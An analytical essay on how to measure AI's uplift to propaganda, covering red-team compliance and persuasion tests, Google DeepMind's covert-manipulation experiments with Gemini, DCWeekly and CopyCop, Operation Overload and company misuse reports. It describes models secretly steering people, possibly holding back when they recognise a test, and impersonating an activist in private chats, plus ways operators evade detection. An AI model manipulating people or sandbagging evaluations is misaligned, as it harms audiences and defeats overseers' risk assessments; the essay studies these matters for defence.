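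The accounts also provide evidence about reach, which survey experiments can't measure. They operated for four months and collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. The researchers say that no user suggested that AI had written the comments. A propagandist would value keeping accounts running undetected at least as much as a high persuasion rate. However, the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view, so accounts that constantly argued with strangers stood out less there than they might elsewhere.

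## Red-team tests and trials with human operators

In the Reddit experiment, researchers ran the accounts themselves with a system they had built for that forum, so the results do not show how much a working propagandist would gain from AI. AI companies look for this kind of misuse before they release a model, often through red-teaming, a term that covers tests with different purposes. In a compliance test, testers ask a model for propaganda and count how often it refuses. In a rating exercise, people judge how persuasive the model's output seems. Only an operator trial measures uplift to an operator, because it compares operators who use AI with a randomly chosen group who work without it.

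### Whether a model complies

Before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, focusing on how malicious users might exploit it. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model rarely gave overtly harmful responses.

Even if a model rarely complies, a persistent user can succeed. If a model complied with a random 5% of requests, someone who tried 45 versions of the same request would have a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90). The user could also switch models, and the small models that Olejnik tested on political personas refused no requests. Much propaganda also isn't overtly harmful, and a request for an opinion article on drone strikes, or for 50 ways to word a caption, could equally come from a student or an advertiser.

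Compliance tests measure whether a company's safeguards work, but not what the user would have done without the model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google's expert red-teamers have a baseline summary of what is available on the internet alone at each stage of an attack, and they try to get something better from the model. Google describes no such exercise for influence operations.

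### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

In 2024, OpenAI rated its reasoning model o1 a "medium risk" for persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that OpenAI relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought the model's messages were, without experimental evidence that the messages changed anyone's mind. They cite earlier research that found perceived and actual persuasiveness are rarely correlated.

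One likely reason is that people rate a message highly when they already agree with it. Suppose 80 of 100 raters support a new tax and give a rousing speech for it 9 out of 10, while the 20 opponents give it 2. The speech averages 7.6 but persuades nobody. A dry fact sheet might get 6 from everyone and persuade five opponents. Raters may also reward good writing, which matters less once every message is competently written.

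Ratings sometimes track real persuasive effects. In the contest with champion debaters, slowing the AI down and shortening its messages lowered both its persuasive effect and participants' ratings of its arguments. But a company can't know in advance whether its ratings will track real effects. Chen and colleagues warn that the error could go in either direction, so the o1 rating might have been too high or too low.

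Anthropic's 2024 persuasion test avoided this problem by asking people how far they supported a claim before and after they read an argument for it. Chen and colleagues consider this a true measure of effectiveness but found weaknesses in the comparison with human writers. Repeat participants were much more common among readers of the human arguments, and Anthropic compared results across claims instead of within each claim.

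OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, but other developers kept testing for it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed method. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or chose between two nutritional supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five turns with the model, which was secretly trying to move them towards one option.

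The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal in two conditions. In one they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or make things up. Participants could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They did not know that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

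| Subject | AI compared with the cards | Effect of telling AI to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed sides, hardened their view or agreed to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people changed sides, hardened their view or invested their bonus | More people hardened their view |
| Health | Mixed: without manipulative instructions, AI hardened fewer views than the cards did | More people changed sides |

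The policy studies come closest to propaganda. In them, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they didn't, but the extra manipulation brought no detectable gain. The two conditions were therefore about equally useful to propagandists, who don't care whether they persuade people by fair means, though a compliance test would have rated the first as far more dangerous.

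The researchers used a language model to count the tactics after checking its judgement against human annotations. The counts were higher when another chatbot played the participant, which is one more reason to distrust simulated audiences. There were also significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, so a company that tests only British or American participants may misjudge the effect elsewhere.

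These experiments measure real changes in belief, but they compare AI conversations with a set of cards, which is an easy baseline. A conversation with either an AI or a human differs from a set of cards in length, attention and the chance to ask questions. For an influence operation, a conversation with a paid human would have been a much better comparison. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

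Google used a smaller version of the study to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached its manipulation threshold. Among 610 people in the UK, the model beat the cards on most measures but showed no significant improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the results were not near its alert thresholds, which it sets to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. The sample was too small to detect a modest improvement between the two models. Even if each model had talked to 421 people, the total in the chatbot condition, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. The comparison with the cards guards against missing a gradual build-up of such improvements.

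In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of warning levels for harm that is significant but not severe, with one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none for manipulation. It also argued against costly security measures for models that reach the manipulation threshold, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. That may be right, but the experiments did not test how society would respond.

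Models may also recognise a test and hold back. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Manipulation tests would also understate the risk if a model argued less forcefully whenever it suspected an experiment.

### A model trial from biology

None of these tests included human operators. Researchers in other fields have compared how people perform difficult tasks with and without AI. In a cybersecurity study reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), participants attempted one simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one with a language model. Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without, while experts completed 6% fewer with it. The differences were not statistically significant, and because everyone used the model second, practice or fatigue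 could account for them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much stronger trial. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without instructions or human help, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

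The researchers took unusual care over the control group. They blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Only 4 of the 76 later reported using AI for the study. Two coordinators who did not judge the results collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together, so the assessors could not tell which came from AI users.

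The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the completion rate from 6.6% to as little as about 1.6%, or raised it to as much as about 17%.

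The trial does not rule out that AI makes a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower in both groups, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More detailed measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main outcome.

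We can infer little about propaganda from this finding, partly because the models are now old. The task also matters, because a person still has to keep the cells alive after a language model explains how, whereas the model can write a propaganda article itself. I therefore expect AI to raise a propagandist's output by more than it raised success in this laboratory.

The method carries over much better, including blocking AI tools, keeping assessors unaware of who had used AI, and tracking partial progress.

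### What practitioners in India and Taiwan report

No published trial appears to have randomly given or denied AI to people running an influence campaign. *IO Factory*, by Olejnik and colleagues, reviews research on AI-enabled influence that covers AI swarms, automated propaganda, mixed human and AI activity, and simulations. The nearest substitute for such a trial is to ask people who run influence campaigns.

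For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to what they call defenders, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to creators, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers. The defenders had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly because they feared prosecution or damage to their reputations.

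The interviewees described three practical gains:

- **Avoiding detection.** An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT produced more varied captions than a hired writer, which made it harder for fact-checkers to spot a paid campaign.
- **Changing format.** Consultants could turn a text message or an image into a video, and Taiwanese fact-checkers saw content farms move from text into video.
- **Working across languages.** A consultant from northern India could follow local staff elsewhere in the country because they used ChatGPT to translate their messages into English.

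These accounts show which part of the job AI changed. In India, where labour is cheap, operators still paid people to post the captions and used AI only to vary the wording. The accounts also suggest a baseline for each gain. Machine translation existed before ChatGPT, so the consultant's example shows marginal uplift only if the older tools handled those languages worse. That is plausible, but the interviews did not test it.

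Self-reports cannot establish the size of a gain. Over the weeks of the laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Consultants may also exaggerate what AI does for them because they sell AI services, or play it down because they fear legal consequences. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so the evidence there consists of what defenders inferred. One online forum's founder, for example, suspected a group of accounts because they argued fluently in both Chinese and English.

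Daepp and colleagues also cite the experiment by Dash and colleagues as showing that reworded posts create a stronger impression of public agreement than identical copies, but the difference was not significant. The experiment better supports the influencer's claim about avoiding detection, at least by software.

Interviews can therefore support a claim that some operators use AI for a particular task, and operators can explain why they prefer it to what they used before, but this isn't evidence that AI makes them twice as productive, let alone twice as persuasive.

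### A trial of people running campaigns

A trial could measure those gains directly. The participants should be people who already do similar work, such as political consultants, copywriters and social media managers. Researchers could also recruit novices, but should randomise and report them separately, because AI may help one group more than the other.

Participants would have two days to run a campaign on a harmless local question, such as whether an invented town should build a library or a swimming pool. Both groups would have a search engine without AI summaries, machine translation, stock images and $500 to spend on freelance writers or advertising. One group would also have current AI models. People in that group could spend the money they save on writers on advertising to reach more readers.

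The campaigns would run on a closed copy of a social media platform. Paid volunteers would scroll through a feed that mixed campaign posts with ordinary ones, and could ignore whatever they liked. The trial could then measure each stage separately:

- **Production:** how many pieces editors accept as good enough to publish.
- **Reach:** how many readers stop to read a post, and how many posts survive a team of moderators looking for coordinated accounts.
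- **Persuasion:** how far readers' opinions have moved a month later, compared with readers whose feeds contained no campaign.

Editors, moderators and readers would not know which campaigns had used AI. Since AI writing can be recognisable, the researchers should also ask the editors to guess which campaigns used it, and report how often the editors were right.

The number of participants depends on how much results vary from person to person and on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

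People per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

Suppose people using existing tools produce 20 acceptable pieces on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a gain of 5 pieces would matter. Each group needs 15.7 × (10 ÷ 5)² ≈ 63 people. If the two groups' averages turned out equal, the margin of error would be about 3.5 pieces either way, small enough to rule out a gain of 5.

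Measuring persuasion requires more people. If individual readers' opinion shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, and the campaigns' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, then with 100 readers per campaign, the campaigns' average results will have a standard deviation of √(2² + 25² ÷ 100) ≈ 3.2 points.

| Invented planning figures | Standard deviation | Difference to detect | People per group |
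|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable pieces | 10 | 5 | 63 |
| Acceptable pieces, at the stricter 1-in-200 standard | 10 | 5 | 107 |
| Average change in readers' opinions | 3.2 points | 1 point | 161 |

Detecting a one-point difference in persuasion would take 322 campaigners and 32,200 readers. A trial of 126 campaigners, paid $50 an hour, would cost about $100,000 in wages. It could answer the production question and, with 100 readers per campaign, detect a persuasion difference of about 1.6 points. A pilot should come first to estimate the standard deviation. In the laboratory trial, for example, each group would need four times as many people if the real standard deviation were 20 pieces instead of 10.

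Ethics would limit how realistic the trial could be. Readers would have to agree beforehand to see posts from people secretly trying to influence them, and learn afterwards which posts those were. The campaigns could not concern a real election, target vulnerable people or appear on a public platform. The researchers should also withhold the most effective campaigns and the matching opinion data, as the UK AI Security Institute does with its persuasion transcripts. An advisory board that included national security experts reviewed the ethical risks of Hong and colleagues' work and authorised its publication. A propaganda trial would need a similar review.

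Within those limits, the trial could not reproduce a state's network of broadcasters and long-established accounts, or the months an operation may spend building an audience. It would give a sound estimate of how much AI adds to two days of skilled work, but only studies of real campaigns can show how much of that gain holds in practice.

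## DCWeekly: a Russian propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The best study of a real campaign's move to AI is about DCWeekly.org, a website that posed as a Washington news outlet. In December 2023, Linvill and Warren's *Infektion's Evolution* exposed the site as part of a Russia-linked operation. The BBC, working with their team at Clemson University, reported on it the same month. Linvill and Warren had traced a false story that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. DCWeekly was the only outlet aimed at Americans that they found carrying the story.

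The site's 17 listed journalists all appeared to be invented. It used a photograph of the author Judy Batalion for its senior political correspondent and one of a male German IT worker for its female crime reporter. When the site relaunched in 2021, it shared an IP address with websites linked to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. The security company Recorded Future's report on the sites that followed, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), notes that Dougan denied those sites were part of a Russian influence operation.

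DCWeekly gave invented stories an American source. At least 12 of them followed the same route. A supposed witness appeared in a video on a new social media account, African or Arabic news sites wrote it up, and DCWeekly then ran its own version. The site also constantly published ordinary news, which shows the clearest signs of AI and which Wack and colleagues think served mainly as a backdrop for the invented stories.

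### Dating the switch

For over a year, DCWeekly copied about 400 articles a week, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit. It used find-and-replace software to swap the source's name for its own, which turned The Gateway Pundit's founder, for example, into "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft".

On 20 September 2023, DCWeekly began publishing articles with original wording. Searches for snippets of these articles found no matches, but many had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a Fox News story from the same day as the article. Some contained remarks that the AI model had addressed to the operators. One, published on the first day, included a statement that "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" had generated it. Linvill and Warren estimated that such remarks appeared in under 1% of the articles.

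The wording changed on the same day as the first leak, so the site probably began rewriting articles with AI on that date. It is less certain that the site used no AI before then, because Linvill and Warren found an article from May 2023 that looks like an AI translation of a Dutch piece.

Wack and colleagues downloaded the site's archive after identifying the operation but before anyone exposed it, so the operators had no reason yet to change their behaviour. The automatic numbering of the posts suggested that few were missing. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

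### Output and range of topics

After the switch to AI, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues left those months out of the comparison to avoid exaggerating the gain.

They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests whether output jumps at the date of the switch, and found a statistically significant jump. However, this method usually gives most weight to the weeks nearest that date, and the slump came just before the switch. The test is good evidence that output rose suddenly, but the 2.4 figure is a better guide to how much it rose.

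To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software that sorts vocabulary into 28 topics and estimates what share of each article belongs to each one. They then calculated each article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread across topics:

Entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₈ ln p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article on the first topic, and so on. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. For an article with two topics, that is roughly like going from a 92–8 split to an 84–16 split.

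This is weak evidence that the site covered more subjects, because entropy describes the mix within each article. A site that published 28 articles, each on a different single subject, would score 0. AI rewriting could also raise the score without widening the coverage. In their standard instructions, the operators told the model to be negative about big corporations and drug companies, and dozens of articles on the Israel–Hamas war included cynical remarks about those companies. The change of sources is stronger evidence. Before the switch, DCWeekly relied on a few highly partisan English-language sites. Afterwards it could add a slant to Fox News articles and translate Russian-language state media.

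The articles' subjects also changed. A second program scored articles from June and October for mentions of guns and of crime. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Because Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, and both increases remained large. The increases could still reflect what Fox News chose to report rather than what the operators wanted.

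### A survey of 880 Americans

Publishing more could have made the articles worse. To check, Wack and colleagues randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to Americans recruited through Prolific. As in the GPT-3 survey experiment, they measured agreement with each article's main claim. They also asked how credible the website seemed.

Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published p-value of 0.513 implies a margin of error of about 0.036, so the survey rules out a large loss of credibility. If the persuasion result was about as precise, AI could have reduced the articles' persuasive effect by 3 points out of 100 without the survey detecting it.

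The margins of error also don't account for which articles happened to be chosen. The sample had only ten articles from several months' output, so one unusually weak or strong article could move the average. The researchers chose each article's main claim themselves, although people who had not read the articles agreed with the claims at similar levels for both periods. The survey used only articles about Ukraine, so it excluded the worst of the early AI rewriting, such as a routine hurricane report that became "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee".

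Professional partisan news writers at RT and The Gateway Pundit wrote most of the older articles. Matching their work was a respectable result for a 2023 model, and a current model would probably do at least as well.

### Readership

Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read DCWeekly. The archive records what the site published, and the survey assigned participants articles to read. Linvill and Warren report that the site had no social media presence of its own, and that its contribution to the spread of each invented story is "impossible to measure with confidence". The same research group later studied how far the operation's false stories spread, but that doesn't show how many people read the site's everyday news.

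By March 2024, CopyCop, the network that grew out of DCWeekly, had uploaded more than 19,000 articles, and most of its sites appeared to post automatically every hour. Yet Recorded Future links the network's "significant engagement" to a much smaller number of targeted articles written by people, which hints that the AI articles were not the main source of that engagement. The company also found visitor-tracking software on the sites, so the operators probably know how many people read the AI articles.

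### Did AI cause the rise in output?

DCWeekly is a single site, and its operators chose when to adopt AI. Anything else that changed at the same time could account for some of the rise.

The most serious rival explanation is that the operation was expanding. The first of the 12 invented stories appeared on DCWeekly on 31 August, and the second on 20 September, the day the site switched to AI. Perhaps new money or a new manager brought both the invented stories and the AI. In that case the site might have published more that autumn even without AI, and the slump in August could have been a pause while the operators reorganised.

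DCWeekly's output had also changed abruptly before, without any sign of AI. In 2021 it stopped publishing in July, came back for one day in October, and resumed in late November. Checking for jumps at other dates would help show how unusual September's was. If an equally large jump had happened before, the timing of September's would be weaker evidence that AI caused it. Comparing DCWeekly with a similar site that kept copying through the same months would be a stronger check, but the study had no such comparison.

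Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other changes inside the operation. Besides using the busier baseline, they point to leaked notes in which the model scored articles for importance, giving 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency. The notes suggest that AI helped choose the articles as well as rewrite them, which could plausibly have saved time, but they do not show how much.

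### Rewriting compared with copying

The baseline is also a problem, because before September 2023 DCWeekly copied its daily news articles and had no staff writing them. Copying takes almost no labour, and software could have copied 2.4 times as many articles, so the rise in output cannot come from faster writing.

AI instead gave the operators more usable material. A site posing as an independent conservative newspaper can't run Fox News articles word for word for long without readers noticing, and the originals lacked the hostility to Ukraine that the operators wanted. Rewriting the articles with AI solved both problems, though it created another when the model's instructions appeared in published articles. The uplift over copying therefore came mainly from disguising the source and adding slant, which may have also let the site publish more.

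A human staff could have done the same work. If each 200-word rewrite took 20 minutes, the site would have needed about six full-time people to produce 100 articles a day. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. At that rate, DCWeekly's 700 articles a week would have taken 280 people. But the agency's staff also made memes and ran fake accounts, so six is much more realistic, and using the larger number would exaggerate AI's contribution.

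The study establishes that a working propaganda operation moved its daily news to AI, kept up a much higher output for over two months, and lost little or no credibility with survey respondents. It also provides strong evidence that AI let the site disguise and slant articles it could not safely have copied. It doesn't establish that AI caused the whole increase, or that the operation would have outperformed a small team of human rewriters.

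### Recognising AI text in a real campaign

To run a before-and-after study, researchers need to know when the operators adopted AI, and they could date this for DCWeekly only because its operators published carelessly. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of recognising AI text on 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop websites, using 2,385 human-written articles from the French news group SIPA Ouest-France for comparison. Both sets date from December 2024 to December 2025.

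Leaked instructions are the most direct evidence. The researchers had a language model check every article for them, and it flagged 238 (9%), on 50 of the sites. One article leaves little doubt, because it opened with a language model's report on how it had followed ten instructions, which included removing references to other media, condemning President Macron and talking about Putin positively.

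The total of 238 is less reliable. In 42 cases the only sign was stray English, including "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", which could just as easily come from copying a web page. Icard and colleagues did not check the detector against human judgements, so nobody knows its error rate. If it wrongly flagged 2% of articles, a site with 25 articles, the median in this collection, would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40), and the count of 50 sites would be much less informative. Running the detector on the SIPA articles would give a rough false-alarm rate, but the paper reports no such test.

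Repeated text is the second sign. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the SIPA articles. But a person can also recycle text by copying and pasting, and on DCWeekly the disappearance of copied text revealed the use of AI.

Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the model. Recorded Future (2025) had concluded that CopyCop was probably using uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. To test this, the researchers asked seven models to rewrite every article in both collections. The method assumes that a model changes AI-written text less than human text, because it already resembles what the model would write. They scored each rewrite as follows:

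Similarity = 1 − (character edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

For example, a 1,500-character article that needs 300 edits has a similarity of 0.8. As predicted, all three Llama models changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles. Two Mistral models, which nobody had suspected, did the same, and one of them showed the strongest effect. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the newspaper articles, and Qwen showed no significant difference.

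The result is consistent with Llama 3 but doesn't identify it as the model used. An article's source, propaganda site or newspaper, explained only about 2% of the variation in similarity, far too little to classify individual articles. Style may account for part of the difference between the two groups, since the newspaper articles contained nearly three times as many quotations. A collection of human-written propaganda would be a better control.

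These signs leave little doubt that the operators used AI widely, and the recovered instructions show what they wanted from it. But the articles all come from after CopyCop adopted AI, so they can't show what the operation gained from it. Icard and colleagues also note that the absence of leaks does not prove human authorship. An operator who deletes the model's remarks before publishing would remove the kind of evidence researchers used to date DCWeekly's switch to AI.

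### Operation Overload

Output rose more at Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that fakes videos and images from well-known media and then asks journalists to check them. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, by Gilbert for WIRED, reports that the investigators CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 unique items from July 2023 to June 2024 and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025. The investigators credited the increase to AI tools that anyone can use for free, such as image generators and voice cloning. Monthly output rose by a factor of about 3.4 if the second period counts as nine months, or about 3.8 if it counts as eight, as Gilbert describes it.

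| | DCWeekly | Operation Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rise | 2.4 times per day | About 3.4 to 3.8 times per month |
| Record of output | Nearly complete archive | Items that investigators found or received |
| Date of AI adoption | 20 September 2023 | None identified |
| Evidence of AI | Original wording and leaked instructions | Investigators' judgement and image-detection software |

The evidence that AI caused this rise is weaker than for DCWeekly. The date of adoption is unknown, so nobody can check whether output jumped afterwards. Some of the increase may also come from better searching, since CheckFirst's first report relied on material from more than 20 fact-checking organisations, while the later one covers platforms such as Bluesky and TikTok. The count also depends on how quickly platforms remove posts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that X sometimes removed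 posts before analysts could record them.

The campaign's general expansion is a plausible alternative explanation here too. CheckFirst said in a webinar notice that the campaign had reached record numbers on every measure, including the number of organisations targeted. Free image generators don't explain the increase in targets. According to Gilbert, the investigators also found that the campaign's emails, up to 170,000 since September 2024, were not written by AI.

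CheckFirst and Reset Tech had direct evidence of AI use in some items. Detection software gave a 99% likelihood that several fake pictures of rioting migrants came from Flux, a German company's image generator, and the investigators produced similar pictures with Flux themselves. The 99% is the software's confidence score, not a measured error rate. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes the collection as a whole as "often AI-generated or deceptively edited", and deceptive editing does not require AI.

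The audience does not seem to have grown as much as the output. Gilbert reports that 13 TikTok accounts reached 3 million views before the platform acted, but views can be faked. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) examined posts from the second quarter of 2025 and found that X had removed 73% of the sampled posts on its platform, up from 20% the quarter before, while TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90%. It found no substantial engagement from real users with the remaining posts, and some of the TikTok accounts had more likes than views.

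## Misuse reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers studying DCWeekly and Operation Overload had to infer AI use from what the operators published. The companies that run the models can read what operators typed, and their misuse reports combine this with what investigators found online. These reports are the best record of which tasks working propagandists give to AI. But the companies don't know what the same people would have achieved without AI, so the reports can rarely establish uplift.

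### How investigators build a case

An investigation usually starts with the company's detection software or a tip. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. Anthropic found one in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators All Eyes on Wagner, and one in Kenya after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Staff then read the account's prompts, the model's replies and any uploaded files. These can include campaign plans, instructions from managers and progress reports, which a social media platform would not see.

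Investigators search websites and social media for the model's wording to find out what happened to the material. A match proves that someone published the text, but not that anyone read it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly see what happens after an operation goes live, so it relies on public research and data from other companies. Operators can also evade the search by rewriting the text. In two cases that OpenAI described in February 2026, someone had removed ChatGPT's em-dashes before publication. Investigators still recognised those articles, but they would probably miss a thoroughly edited one.

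The operators' own figures are weak evidence of reach. Anthropic banned an account linked to a Turkish technology company selling a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official's account, but the software also let users choose how many artificial views each target received.

Investigators never notice some misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A propagandist who makes only such requests may look like an ordinary customer.

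### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, a disinformation researcher who later joined OpenAI, published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
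| Four | Mainstream media carry the content |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The scale ranks operations by where their content spreads, not by how many people see it. In February 2026, OpenAI put an operation at the low end of Category Four because Argentine news sites had run some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. Another operation had a tweet with more than 150,000 views but stayed in Category Three because no mainstream outlet had picked up its content.

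The scale also does not measure harm done in private conversations. An Iranian opposition network had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to Claude. Anthropic rated the network Category Two, but that rating would not reflect whether the conversations persuaded anyone or put anyone in danger.

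The two companies apply the categories slightly differently, so a difference of one category between an OpenAI case and an Anthropic case means little. OpenAI describes Category Three as involving some signs of spread to real audiences. Anthropic gave that rating to a Bangladeshi operation whose videos appeared on three platforms, though it said it had found no evidence of a wider audience beyond the channels that posted them. That sounds more like Category Two as OpenAI describes it.

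### Nine operations that used Claude

| Operators | Main use of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, briefings and staff management | Four |
| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software for fake accounts and voter targeting | Two |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Translating, rewriting and editing news | Not rated |
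| Three Iranian state-linked accounts | Campaign plans, manuals and multilingual content | Three |
| One person promoting Bangladesh's Awami League party | Invented news for videos | Three |
| Iranian opposition network | Impersonation, profiling and social media content | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 political tweets | One |
| One person linked to United Arab Emirates officials | Reports, testimony and files on critics | Three |

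The French and Central African cases show that the volume of content has little to do with its reach. The French agency registered its domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, always in a fixed format that software could publish automatically. The agency also had more than 250 fake X accounts to comment on the articles. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

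The Central African operation worked through a single radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. All Eyes on Wagner says the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The station broadcast the operation's content every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. Claude wrote scripts and posts. It also drew up contracts requiring staff to be loyal to Russia and the country's president, and wrote the criteria that the operators used to score staff articles. The operators then asked Claude which staff to keep and which to dismiss.

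The French agency used AI to produce a lot of content but had to build a readership from scratch. The radio station had its frequency years before Claude existed, so that audience can't be attributed to AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the French sites, because Anthropic disrupted them early in their growth and a new outlet needs time to attract readers. Still, the nine cases generally follow the same pattern, and Anthropic notes that genuine reach was widest where state media distributed the content.

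The Russian state media case may have had the largest audience of any case, but Anthropic gave it no rating. Claude's text appeared in material ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast copy. Anthropic could not determine what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. Even a precise audience figure would not show how much difference AI made, because the outlets' own editors might have filled those slots with similar material anyway.

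### Uplift without a baseline

Anthropic defines uplift in its section on cyberattacks and proposes looking at speed, scale and depth. In the influence cases, it asserts uplift without measuring any of the three. It writes that producing manuals, target databases and staff contracts "would otherwise need a staffed program office", and that the Russian state media workers produced what would normally take a whole editorial team. It does not say how many people or hours the work took, or how much these groups produced before they used Claude.

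Some of these actors already had staff to do this work. The three Iranian accounts belonged to people working in or for state propaganda institutions, and one operation had dozens of activists repackaging material from the security services. Claude may have saved such an institution time, but it did not give it the capabilities of an institution, which it already had. The gain was probably larger for the Bangladeshi who worked alone and produced at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines.

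If a person took 20 minutes to rewrite each of the French network's 8,913 articles, the work would take about 2,970 hours, or nearly a year and a half full-time. On this rough estimate, AI replaced one or two employees in an operation that almost nobody read. That is a substantial saving, but a company with paying clients could have afforded to hire them. Machine translation could have supplied the 20 languages, though probably with more mistakes.

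In Kenya, the operator had already chosen the topic, arguments and hashtags before using Claude. Anthropic concluded that Claude mainly added volume and the appearance of authenticity. It also notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message. Those influencers are the obvious baseline for measuring uplift, and they cost more than a model but bring their own followers.

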